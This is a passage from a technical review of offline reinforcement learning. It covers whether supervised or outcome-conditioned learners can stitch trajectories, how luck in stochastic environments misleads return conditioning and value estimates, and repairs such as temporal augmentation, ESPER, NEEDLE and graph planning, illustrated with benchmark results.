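Much of this difference probably arises because a model trained on searches can test many combinations before it stops, while a model trained on clean solutions commits to one. The search model still scored slightly below the average of the programs it imitated, though it also had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself. Those programs were not especially strong. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Stream of Search used heuristic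 searches, which are shorter but less successful, because exhaustive searches can be too long for a language model's context.

After further training that used success or reward, the model surpassed its teachers, a set of 12 search strategies, on some problems. Three rounds of imitating its own correct searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that used a value network and rewarded correct, short searches raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 problems where the recorded search had failed, but another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those. They also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the strategies could solve, which is better evidence that they surpassed their teachers.

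### Why inefficient traces can teach more

A model can learn better from an inefficient search than from an efficient one, even when both reach the right answer. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the path with the lowest total edge weight through a graph with up to seven layers. Each training example contained the graph, a written trace of the calculation and the answer.

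The efficient traces used dynamic programming, finding the shortest routes to one layer before moving to the next, and averaged 33 steps. The inefficient traces followed one path as deep as it went, then returned to try others, and had to redo work whenever they found a shorter route to an earlier point. They averaged 58 steps. After training on 200,000 examples, only the model trained on inefficient traces generalised reliably to new graphs. It also did better when both models trained on the same amount of text, although it then trained on about a third fewer graphs.

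A model trained on efficient traces still generalised well when given about 340,000 graphs, so the experiment shows a difference in how many examples a model needs, not a limit on what it can learn.

Length alone does not explain the advantage. When Alberghi and colleagues wrote every efficient step twice, the traces averaged 65 steps and the model did slightly worse than with the original traces. When they repeated steps at random, the model tended to get stuck in loops. The model answered 18% of problems correctly when it always chose the most likely next token, with traces averaging 231 steps, and 81% when it sampled at a temperature of 1, with traces averaging 74 steps. Low temperature therefore made the model much worse here, although in the voting account of imitation it removes random errors.

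Their explanation is that inefficient traces are easier to predict. Each step in them usually extends the path just written, whereas dynamic programming often jumps to a different part of the graph. Models trained on the inefficient traces were more confident about each next token, and across the experiments higher confidence correlated with better answers. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that has learned a procedure well will also be more confident when following it.

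The experiment provides little evidence about learning optimal actions from suboptimal ones. Every training trace states its costs correctly, stops building on a partial path once a lower-cost alternative appears, and ends with a lowest-cost path, so the traces are suboptimal only in that they include unnecessary calculation. The program that wrote the traces had already compared the costs, and the model learned to repeat that comparison on new graphs. A closer test would train a model on traces that end in suboptimal paths and measure whether it finds lower-cost ones.

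## Can a learner join parts of different trajectories without dynamic programming?

A path better than any recorded one usually has to combine pieces of several recorded paths. Researchers call this stitching. Dynamic programming does it by design, because a backup carries value from a state to every recorded step that leads there, whichever trajectory the step belongs to. In August 2026, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described the inability to stitch as the central limitation of Decision Transformer.

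A learner can still join trajectories without backups. The plain clone of the three records sometimes does so, but only by chance, and the same chance also produces runs from T that earn nothing. The hard part is joining pieces on purpose to get a result that the user asks for and no recorded run achieved.

### Three abilities with one name

Ghugare and colleagues point out that researchers use "stitching" for three abilities. One is finding good paths that are rare in the data. Suppose a single memoryless policy produced every run, and at each of two junctions it takes a shortcut one time in 100. In 1,000 runs, each shortcut appears about ten times, but only one run in 10,000 takes both. Backups can combine the two shortcuts using the data already collected. A learner that relies on the outcomes of whole runs needs more data, but with enough of it, a run that takes both shortcuts will appear.

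Stitching can also mean improving a policy repeatedly, which requires estimating the value of behaviour that differs from the recorded behaviour. Q-learning does this by taking the maximum over actions at every backup.

The third ability is linking states that never occur in the same trajectory. If everyone who starts at S takes b1 at M, and everyone who starts at T takes b2, no amount of extra data will contain a run from S that takes b2. The three records show what linking is worth. Action a2 has a value of 8, and the value of a1 depends on the method:

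| Method | Calculation for a1 | Value of a1 | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | The return of the only run that took a1 | 5 | a2 |
| Temporal-difference evaluation of the recorded behaviour | 5 + the average value at M, which is 5 | 10 | a1 |
| Q-learning | 5 + the best value at M, which is 10 | 15 | a1 |

Temporal-difference evaluation raises the value of a1 from 5 to 10 only by averaging over all the runs that passed through M, including the one that came from T, without taking a maximum. Joining parts of different trajectories and preferring the best action are therefore separate abilities, although a learner has to compare 10 with 8 to benefit from the join.

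### Why more data does not help

Ghugare and colleagues focus on whether outcome conditioning can link parts of different trajectories. Their main example has five states and two groups of runs. One group always goes up, from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other always goes right, from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. A user then asks for a route from state 2 to state 4. Going up to state 3 and then right would work, and a plain clone does this half the time. But a goal-conditioned clone trains only on goals from later in the same run. No run from state 2 reaches state 4, so the clone never trains on state 2 with state 4 as its goal, even with unlimited data.

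In general, for some states s and goals g,

Σₕ p(h) · pₕ(s) · pₕ(g | s) ≠ p_clone(s) · p_clone(g | s)

Here h is anything the dataset doesn't record, such as who was acting or where they meant to go. The left side is how often training pairs s with g, and the right side is how often a plain clone would visit s and later g. The clone visits each state as often as the data does, so the two sides differ only in how they pair states.

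The accuracy guarantees of supervised learning theory cover new inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. A request for state 4 from state 2 isn't such an input, so the guarantees don't apply, but that doesn't prove the policy will fail. Two simple rules fit the five-state data perfectly and give different results on this request. The rule "in state 2, go up, whatever the goal" leads to state 3 and then to the goal, while "for goal 4, go right, whatever the state" fails at the first step.

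Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer ten times on a similar five-state task. Three models learned to ignore the goal in the starting state and succeeded, while the other seven learned to ignore the state when given that goal and failed. The researchers then varied the recorded behaviour so that the right first action depended on the goal, and all ten models failed. On a seven-state task, the same change reduced successes from ten to zero. They conclude that when outcome conditioning links trajectories, it does so through accidental patterns in the data. Lawson and colleagues, who changed how a clone represents states, similarly trace the problem to the model's inductive biases, meaning the patterns a network tends to learn when several fit the data equally well.

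Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger result for return-conditioned policies. A memoryless return-conditioned policy trains on triples of state, remaining return and action. These triples can be identical in two environments with different rewards, so a learner can't tell from them alone which environment it is in. For example, suppose the three records change so that a1 gives a reward of −5 instead of 5, the step from T gives 10, and the run from S takes b2 while the run from T takes b1. The returns are still 5, 10 and 8, and the triples are the same. But a1 followed by b2 now has a return of only 5, so a2 is the best action at S.

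Zhou and colleagues use this idea to construct two environments with rewards of at most 1 per step. Any such learner must fall at least ½ short of the best return in at least one of them. Both environments are deterministic, and the data contains every action in every state. A Decision Transformer reads whole sequences, so it can recover the individual rewards. Their result for Decision Transformers is weaker because it assumes that the model responds to an unfamiliar request by mixing the recorded behaviours.

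### What the maze benchmarks measured

RvS, a simple supervised policy, seemed to be a counterexample. Given a location as its request, it scored about as well as value-based methods in D4RL's AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and many recorded runs cover only part of the way. Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) wrote in *Offline RL made easier* that this surprised them, because RvS has no Bellman equation to combine a path from A to B with a path from B to C. They suggested that it benefits from "spatial compositionality", meaning that the policy for reaching one place is similar to the policy for reaching a nearby place.

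Ghugare and colleagues found a simpler possible explanation. In the D4RL maze datasets, most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occur together in training trajectories. The recorded robot's direction also tends to depend only on its position. Along the top corridor of the smallest maze, for example, it always goes right, so a policy can do well there without using the goal.

RvS's AntMaze score is therefore poor evidence that supervised learning can link separate trajectories, though the spatial explanation could still account for part of the score. The value-based methods' high scores in these mazes are also poor evidence of linking, because they may come from picking the best of several recorded routes.

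To test linking directly, Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in mazes of the same shapes. Each data-collecting policy travelled between random points in its own region, so location no longer determined direction. The regions overlapped only slightly, and each test started in one region and ended in another. Both RvS and Decision Transformer did badly. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

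Their remedy, temporal augmentation, changes the training goals. Before training, a standard clustering algorithm groups similar states from the whole dataset. For half of the training examples, the program then picks a random state from the same group as the original goal and replaces the goal with a state that came later in the random state's trajectory. In the five-state example, one training example has the action "up" in state 2 and state 3 as the goal. Another trajectory passes through state 3 on its way to state 4, so the program can change the goal to state 4. The clone then has an example of going up from state 2 to reach state 4.

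Temporal augmentation improved RvS on five of the six mazes and on all four tasks with camera images. In one of the image tasks, each data-collecting policy picked up only one of two keys, and the user requested a return of 2, which requires picking up both. Across the ten tasks, success rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

This method links trajectories without dynamic programming, values or any preference for short routes. The augmented clone learns that an action can lead to a goal, but not whether a different action would get there sooner. Each replacement joins only two trajectories, so a route through three regions may still be missing from the training examples. The method also needs a measure of which states are close. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance, which worked better than they expected on images, but it treats two points on opposite sides of a thin wall as close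 even though the route between them may be long.

### Moving blocks on a grid

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) question the other half of the conventional view, that temporal-difference learning stitches because it passes value between trajectories. Value can pass directly between two trajectories only if they share a state. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does, and in most realistic tasks trajectories rarely meet, as with the fly. If trajectories never meet, even temporal-difference learning can stitch them only if its network gives similar values to similar states. A Monte Carlo learner can use the same kind of network, so it might be able to stitch too.

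In their benchmark, an agent on a grid without walls picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. They distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, the data contains a route from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, the recorded routes share no waypoint, so the learner has to bridge a gap between them.

The Quarters task tests exact stitching. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the board and the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter, whereas in the test it has to move them to the diagonally opposite one. The Few-to-Many task tests generalised stitching. Some of the boxes start on their targets in training, but none do in the test, so the agent has to move more boxes than it had to in training.

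The tasks also differ in whether they are closed, meaning that a good solution passes only through box arrangements that can occur in training. Few-to-Many is closed because every arrangement can, and only the combination of arrangement and goal is new. Quarters with several boxes is open. If an agent carries one box all the way to the far quarter before moving the rest, the boxes are split between two diagonally opposite quarters, an arrangement that never occurred in training.

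In Quarters, the temporal-difference method was DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. With one box, it was almost perfect in both training and testing. The Monte Carlo methods (contrastive learning and the related C-learning) did much worse in testing than in training, even with one box. With more boxes, only DQN kept any meaningful success, and it too fell to 0% with four. Bortkiewicz and colleagues watched the failures and found that more of them involved unfamiliar arrangements as boxes were added.

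In Few-to-Many, the Monte Carlo methods did much better. After training that required moving only three boxes, contrastive learning still performed well in the four-box test. In a three-box version, where training required moving two, most methods did nearly as well in the test as in training, and DQN had almost no gap between the two. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which performed poorly throughout, probably because it explored badly.

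Enlarging the critic (the network that estimates values) from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the critic's size matters more for stitching than the choice between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning. But they tested size only in the closed task, so their results do not show that a larger critic would help Monte Carlo methods in Quarters or make DQN work with four boxes.

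Quasimetric networks lowered success and widened the gap. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think this is because every move on the grid can be undone in the same number of steps, so there is no benefit in a network that can represent a different distance in each direction. That seems plausible, and would make the grid an unfavourable test of these networks.

### How both papers can be right

The two sets of experiments agree on their most similar tasks. Quarters with one box, like the maze tests, pairs two familiar halves that no training task combined, and the methods without backups did badly in both. Few-to-Many is less demanding because an agent that can move two boxes to their targets has to do much the same for a third. A network that has learned roughly how far each box is from its target may already give sensible values for three boxes.

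The two studies also tested different learners. Ghugare and colleagues tested policies that imitate recorded actions, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested critics and let the agent favour actions with higher estimated values. This preference is an explicit optimality term, even when the values come from Monte Carlo learning. The second study is therefore evidence that a learner can sometimes stitch without temporal-difference learning, but not that it can stitch by imitation alone.

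The agents also collected 500 million steps of their own experience. As an agent improves, its new runs reflect its better behaviour, so its Monte Carlo estimates improve too. Exploration may also have made the test easier than it looks, because contrastive learning uses any later state in a run as a goal. An agent that happened to move all three boxes during practice would have trained on the supposedly new combination. A learner with a fixed dataset has neither advantage. In the earlier experiments with very deep networks, extra depth lowered contrastive learning's scores on two of three fixed datasets.

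Bortkiewicz and colleagues chose a small grid so that they could check exactly which states an agent had visited. But the results come from a task with six actions, one reward for finishing and no separate policy network. They don't show whether the same pattern holds for robots with continuous movements.

### Repairs that look for the best combination

One way to help outcome conditioning is to generate runs that the dataset lacks. Zhou and colleagues train a model of the environment and a policy that imitates the data, then let that policy act inside the model. They keep a simulated run only if its predicted return is higher than the best return in the dataset, and train a return-conditioned policy on the runs they keep.

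The best return in the three records is 10, so the program keeps only the clone's 15-point runs, and the new policy takes a1 and then b2. The method uses no backups, so it doesn't need Bellman completeness. The improvement comes from discarding every run that doesn't beat the best recorded return. One weakness is that the threshold is the same for every starting state. If the best possible return from some starting state were 9, the program would discard every run from that state.

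Zhou and colleagues tested a new method in a point maze where the data contained a long detour to the goal and a short path that stopped partway. The best recorded run scored 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer and 34.8 for conservative Q-learning. They also tested three simulated two-stage robot tasks, such as opening a drawer and then taking out an object. Each recorded run attempted only one stage.

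| Task | Imagined runs, then return conditioning | Plain cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it in a tray | 48% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| Open a drawer and take out an object | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| Close one drawer, open another, take out an object | 68% | 61% | 34% | 0% |

In both drawer tasks, a plain clone, which is given no request, joined the two stages more often than conservative Q-learning did. On the last task, its result differed from the new method's by no more than the spread between training runs. Cloning joins stages easily when the recorded action in each situation is usually the right one. Decision Transformer never completed a task. The recorded runs that earned the reward began with the first stage already done, so none of them showed how to earn it from the start.

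*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adds a value to the request instead. Its method estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach a goal after each action. It then uses expectile regression, as implicit Q-learning does, to estimate the highest such probability among the recorded actions, and gives this to the policy as the value its action should achieve.

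Their explanation of why this should link trajectories has a gap. In their example, one run goes from A through X to B, another goes from C through X to G, and the user wants to get from A to G. They put the chance of reaching G after stepping from A to X at one half, which is the temporal-difference answer. But their estimator learns from pairs within the same run, and no run from A reached G, so an exact fit would give zero. The values 10 and 5 for a1 differ in the same way. Any linking must come from how the estimator generalises to pairs it never trained on.

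The method seems to generalise usefully. On Ghugare and colleagues' maze datasets, it consistently outperformed temporal augmentation, which often produced routes that ran into walls. Lei and colleagues also tried a return-conditioned version on the six D4RL AntMaze datasets, where its scores totalled 316, compared with 126 for Decision Transformer, 371 for conservative Q-learning and 432 for implicit Q-learning. These are best scores rather than final ones, and the D4RL mazes are the ones with the familiar pairs.

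A third fix changes how the target return is updated during a run. Decision Transformer subtracts each reward from its target, so a run that starts with a low target keeps aiming for a low total return. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, instead set the target at every step to the highest return that any recorded run achieved from the current state. They prove that in deterministic environments this does at least as well as the usual procedure with any achievable target.

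If a2 gave a reward of 4 instead of 8, the best recorded return from S would be 5, so the policy would take a1. At M, an ordinary return-conditioned policy would then have a target of 0 and take b1. Liu and colleagues' policy would raise the target to 10 and take b2, for a total return of 15. With the original reward of 8, however, its target at S is 8, so it takes a2 and never reaches M. The policy can use a good continuation once it reaches the state where that continuation starts, but it can't take the continuation into account when choosing earlier actions.

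To fix this, Liu and colleagues relabel the data. Working backwards through each run, the program replaces the return from step h with

new return = rₕ + max(the run's own new return from step h + 1, the best return found so far from the next state)

One pass changes the label of a1 from 5 to 5 + 10 = 15, and the policy then chooses a1. For runs of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that the recorded actions allow, if nothing happens by chance. Each pass adds a reward to the best value of the next state, as a Bellman backup does. Liu and colleagues distinguish the procedure from dynamic programming because each pass uses returns found in the previous pass instead of requiring the optimal values, but dynamic programming also starts with imperfect values and improves them in passes.

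Their experiments suggest that the repetition matters. On two medium-sized AntMaze datasets, the versions without dynamic programming scored between 0.2 and 3.4 out of 100. A version that also learned values through backups scored about 50 on the one dataset where they report it. Lei and colleagues' method reached about 50 on both datasets without backups, so methods without backups don't always score low, but the comparison is rough because the two papers report scores differently.

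### Repairs that write new training data

Temporal augmentation changes the goal attached to a recorded action. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) goes further and creates new actions that connect one recording to another. Its method, NEEDLE, works with camera-equipped robots, whose recordings almost never share a state. It needs only the images, the robot's readings of its own position, and a label marking each run as a success or failure.

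NEEDLE looks for three kinds of connection, which they call bridges. A bridge can cut out a detour within a successful run, lead from one successful run to a quicker one, or lead from a failed run to a successful one. For two successful runs, the number of steps saved is

steps left in the original run − (length of the bridge + steps left in the run it joins)

If a robot has 100 steps left, and a 15-step bridge leads to a point in another run with 60 steps left, the bridge saves 25 steps. NEEDLE discards any bridge between successful runs that does not save steps.

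A connection also has to be physically possible. One network proposes actions that might lead from the first camera view to the second. Another, the verifier, predicts whether those actions will reach the second view and in how many steps. Both learn from short stretches of the recordings, including failed runs, which still show which movements lead from one moment to the next. The final policy then trains by imitation on the original data plus the accepted bridges. NEEDLE trains the policy to produce a bridge's actions from the recorded images at and just before the bridge's start, without generating images for the middle.

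On real robots, with 50 trials per task, NEEDLE's success rate was higher than that of the strongest alternative on each task, by 24 percentage points for folding sweaters and 18 for placing dishes in a rack. The alternatives often repeated a clumsy movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve. In three simulated tasks, NEEDLE also had higher average success than advantage-weighted cloning and a method built on implicit Q-learning, both of which use backups.

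When Ren and colleagues trained policies on the same number of unverified bridges, success on the hardest simulated task fell from 53.2% to 20.4%. Even among the bridges the verifier accepted, only 61% to 78%, depending on the task, ended within 5 cm of where they should.

NEEDLE has no backups and its policy only imitates, but it still uses optimality to choose its data. It compares the number of steps left until success, which is an observed value, to decide which new actions to add. Temporal augmentation makes no such comparison, so it can teach a cloned policy how to reach a new goal but not which of two routes to prefer. The comparison only helps when the recordings differ in quality. On three simulated tasks whose demonstrations were already close to optimal, NEEDLE improved on plain cloning by 0 to 4 percentage points.

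## What happens when success depended on luck?

A route assembled from recorded steps works only if each step leads to the same place when repeated. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a successful run may include a bad choice that happened to turn out well.

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and the data contains both equally often. Every run with a return of 1 took the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. Plain behaviour cloning averages 0.5. More data doesn't help, because the gamble remains the only way to get a return of 1.

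### What the guarantee requires

The example is a case that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use to show the limits of their theorem on outcome conditioning. Besides return coverage, the probability α of earning the requested return in the data, the theorem relies on two assumptions:

- Near-determinism: each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the actual result differs from these with probability at most ε. The starting state can still vary at random.
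- A consistent target: the requested return falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as in Decision Transformer.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall over H steps is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H², as given earlier.

The example has only one step, so the target is automatically consistent. Half the runs include the gamble and a tenth of those win, so α is 0.05. The gamble departs from its usual result a tenth of the time, so ε is 0.1. The bound is 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2, which is useless because no return can exceed 1. The example violates near-determinism, in the sense that ε is far too large for the coverage α.

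A smaller ε would not fix the policy. If the gamble succeeded once in 1,000 tries and the safe action gave a reward of 0.999, ε would be 0.001, but α would fall to 0.0005. The bound would still be about 2, and the policy would still always gamble. The coverage has to come from runs in which the actions, rather than luck, produced the return.

Asking for 0.9 solves this problem, but a modest request can fail in others. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with three actions that are equally common in the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never gives exactly 1. Two-thirds of the runs that earned 1 took the first action and one-third took the second, so a policy asked for 1 averages ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17.

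Sometimes no requested return makes the policy choose the better action reliably. In the earlier task, the two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and people usually choose the worse one. The only possible returns are 0 and 1, and a policy asked for 1 still chooses the worse action half the time. With enough data, Q-learning finds the better action in all of these tasks because it compares the actions' average rewards.

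### Asking for an outcome that matches the objective

Russo replies that such failures occur because the requested outcome doesn't match the objective. The user wants a high average return, but "earned exactly 1" is a different goal, and the gamble is the only way to achieve it.

Russo's remedy is to scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each run a success with probability equal to its return. Any policy's success rate then equals its average return. In the opening example, 90% of the safe runs and 10% of the gambles are labelled successes. A policy that imitates the successes takes the safe action 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5.

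For any other definition of success, Russo derives the ratio

(gain with that definition) / (gain with the faithful label) = √(I′ / I) × correlation

Each gain is the expected advantage of the new policy's actions over the recorded behaviour. I is the action-influence under the faithful label, I′ is the action-influence under the other definition of success, and the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions. If success means earning more than 0.95, I′ is 1 and I is 0.64, but the correlation is −1. The ratio of the gains is −1.25, so the gain of 0.32 becomes a loss of 0.40. If success means earning more than 0.5, the correlation is +1 and the policy earns about 0.83, slightly more than with the faithful label. A threshold can therefore help if it ranks the actions correctly.

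The reply explains the worst failures but leaves two problems. First, a single round of imitation may still be far from optimal even when success matches the objective, as in the task with the 90% and 10% actions.

The second is that successful runs contain lucky events as well as good actions, and a policy can copy only the actions. Suppose a robot's first step leaves it on firm ground 10% of the time and on ice 90% of the time. If it always succeeds from firm ground and succeeds from ice one time in nine, only half of the successful runs will be on ice. The trained robot will still land on ice 90% of the time, so ice is underrepresented in the examples it learns from. Russo's bound on the effect of imperfect training includes a term for this mismatch. The mismatch disappears when each action has a fixed result, as when a language model adds words to a text.

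### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Another solution is to remove luck from the description of the outcome. Paster and colleagues consider a policy that sees the whole history and fits unlimited data exactly. They prove that it reliably achieves a requested outcome if and only if knowing the outcome does not change the probability of any next state, given the history and the action taken. "Chose to gamble" meets this condition, but "won the gamble" does not, because it reveals how the gamble turned out.

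Their method, ESPER, learns suitable descriptions by sorting runs into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and a second tries to use them to predict the next state. The first network minimises

−β₁ log p(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log p(next state | history, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the terms. The first term favours clusters that reveal what the agent did, and the second penalises clusters that help predict what the environment did. ESPER then replaces each run's return with an estimate of its cluster's average return, and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these labels. In the opening example, every safe run gets 0.9 and every gamble gets 0.1, including those that won.

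On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where tiles appear at random, Paster and colleagues report success rates of 81% for ESPER, 70% for conservative Q-learning and 57% for Decision Transformer. Twenty times more data did not improve the return-conditioned policy. ESPER also came closer to whatever return the user requested, which is useful when nobody can try out different targets. However, ESPER needs a reasonable model of the environment, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable.

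In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out two further problems with ESPER. Its test covers random next states but not random rewards, so it can miss luck that appears only in the reward. ESPER can also give the same label to two very different behaviours with equal average returns. A policy conditioned on that return will mix them, even if the mixture works badly.

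Their own method gives the policy a learned summary z of the run's future, subject to two constraints:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The summary z can contain information about which actions the agent will take, but it must add nothing about rewards or next states beyond what the history and current action already provide. Limiting the amount of information in z is not enough, because a tight limit removes useful information about actions and a loose one lets z encode luck.

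A second network learns V(z), the average return of runs with summary z. When the agent acts, the program samples many summaries and gives the policy the one with the highest V(z). Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return then equals V(z), if the constraints hold and both networks fit the data exactly.

They tested this on the task with a good but rarely chosen action, using 1,000 samples. Their method was close to optimal however rare the good action was, while return conditioning chose each action about half the time. In FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent often slips sideways, the methods performed similarly when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, Decision Transformer was little better than plain cloning, but their method still performed reasonably well.

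Both repairs bring back value estimates. ESPER puts them in the labels. Yang and colleagues' method uses them to choose between whole patterns of behaviour, and this choice is an explicit optimality term. Neither method uses backups, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs still falls short at joining parts of different trajectories.

Advantage labels remove luck in a similar way if the advantage is an expected value. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) computes such an advantage from the values that implicit Q-learning produces. With τ = 0.7, V in the opening example is 0.66, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.24 and the gamble has an advantage of −0.56, whether or not the gamble won.

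Labels based on observed outcomes are less reliable. If the advantage is the observed reward minus the average of 0.5, a winning gamble gets +0.5 and the safe action gets +0.4. Labelling every action with a positive advantage as good produces a policy that gambles only one time in 11, but labelling only the top 5% of actions as good selects only winning gambles. The advantage for the RECAP robots depends partly on what happened over the next 50 steps, so a lucky event in those steps can lead to a positive label.

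### How value and distance estimates treat luck

Averaging over chance protects a value-based method from lucky outcomes only if the data contains enough attempts at each action. Suppose ten different gambles each appear once in the data, and each has a 10% chance of paying 1. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them won. Any gamble that won will have an estimated value of 1, so taking the maximum selects it over the safe option worth 0.9.

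Some estimators are biased towards lucky outcomes even with unlimited data. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that when an expectile is applied directly to the value of what happened next, both lucky transitions and good actions raise the estimate. Implicit Q-learning prevents this by learning a separate Q, but several goal-reaching methods learn only V and so lack this protection.

Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to the goal one time in three and otherwise to a dead end. The table shows what each method would learn with unlimited data and no discounting.

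| Method | Treatment of the possible exits | Estimated chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning with a separate Q | Averages over them | 0.33 |
| Contrastive learning | Counts how often each future occurred | 0.33 |
| Temporal Metric Distillation | Averages exp(−distance) over them | 0.33 |
| Expectile of V alone, τ = 0.9 | Gives good exits nine times the weight of bad ones | 0.82 |
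| Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) | Treats every recorded step as an available route | 1 |

If a safe walk to the goal has a value of 0.7, the last two methods wrongly choose the teleporter. QRL does so because its constraint limits the distance across every recorded step, including a single lucky jump.

In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built a teleporter maze to test this. It is the same size as their large maze, but stepping into a black hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. For a four-legged robot trained on long runs, contrastive learning fell from 83% in the large maze to 53% in the teleporter maze. HIQL, which learns only V and uses it to choose waypoints, fell from 91% to 42%. For a simple moving point, QRL fell from 86% to 4%.

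Park and colleagues conclude that methods without a separate Q perform worse when outcomes depend on chance. GCIVL is an exception, since its score for the four-legged robot rose from 16% to 39% even though it learns only V. Teleporters can occasionally carry a weak agent to a goal it could not have reached by walking, so a change in score does not measure optimism alone.

### Path mirages

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls a route a "path mirage" when it looks reliable because a few recorded runs were lucky. Its method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), looks for places where the future is hard to predict, then checks where each one can lead.

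A transformer first learns to predict the next few actions and states. BGP scores each state by the uncertainty of these predictions over five steps, and groups the most uncertain states into clusters, usually 50 to 100. Each cluster supplies one landmark. The cost of travelling from landmark i to landmark j on the way to goal g is

cost = E[ max(0, d(s_k, g) − d(s_i, g)) ]

where s_i is a state near landmark i, s_k is a state in any cluster that recorded runs reach after landmark j, and d is the estimated distance to the goal. A connection costs nothing if every continuation brings the agent closer. If any continuation leads to a place with no known route to the goal, its distance is infinite and BGP removes the connection.

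BGP computes the distances by adding up short hops between landmarks, using a value function V learned with expectiles. V can still overestimate value when success depended on luck, but BGP trains it only on short segments of each trajectory, which limits how far an error can spread. A standard shortest-path algorithm then picks the landmarks, and HIQL's policy steers the agent from one to the next.

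The table gives success rates in percent. GCIQL is the goal-conditioned form of implicit Q-learning, and TMD is Temporal Metric Distillation.

| Maze and data | GCIQL | HIQL | QRL | Contrastive | TMD | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long runs | 34 | 91 | 75 | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot, teleporters, long runs | 35 | 42 | 35 | 53 | 27 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot, teleporters, short runs | 17 | 36 | 24 | 31 | 29 | 92 |
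| Four-legged robot, teleporters, random exploration | 7 | 34 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 93 |
| Moving point, teleporters, long runs | 24 | 18 | 4 | 24 | 28 | 99 |
| Moving point, teleporters, short runs | 25 | 34 | 9 | 4 | 29 | 98 |

The first four columns use Park and colleagues' original scores because Bae and colleagues copied some of them incorrectly. For example, they list GCIVL's scores for the moving point with teleporters, 45% and 44%, as contrastive learning's. BGP's lead remains large after the correction, though its scores come from the best settings that Bae and colleagues found.

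TMD's rule averages over chance, and Myers and colleagues designed it partly to fix the failures of earlier quasimetric methods in random environments. It beats QRL in four of the five teleporter rows, but contrastive learning surprisingly beats it by 26 points in one of them. One possible reason is that TMD's network is built to always satisfy the triangle inequality, while it has to learn to average over chance through training and may learn this poorly.

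Planning with a graph does not solve the problem by itself. GAS, a graph planner that does not check where uncertain steps may lead, scored 93% with the four-legged robot in the large maze on long runs but 39% with teleporters. Replacing the weights on BGP's graph connections with ordinary estimated distances cut its average success on two teleporter datasets from 91% to 44%. Choosing landmarks at random cut it to 69%, and training on whole runs instead of short stretches cut it to 84%.

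BGP's rule for dead ends is based on the worst case rather than the average. This suits a maze where a third of teleports end in a dead end and a safe route usually exists. But BGP would also remove a shortcut that saved an hour and failed once in 1,000 attempts, if the data contained such a failure. An agent that maximised its average return might reasonably take the shortcut.

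## Which methods suffer most as tasks get longer?

As tasks get longer, outcome conditioning and dynamic programming run into different problems. Outcome conditioning learns from whole trajectories that went well, and these can become extremely rare. Dynamic programming needs only the individual steps, but it trains each estimate towards another estimate, so an error near the goal can pass through every backup on the way to the start.

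### When almost no run is good enough

The near-determinism theorem depends on the probability of earning the requested return, which can be tiny in a long task even if the environment is deterministic. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, the right action earns a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only one time in ten. In the worse branch, the right action earns 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. A wrong action in either branch ends the rewards.

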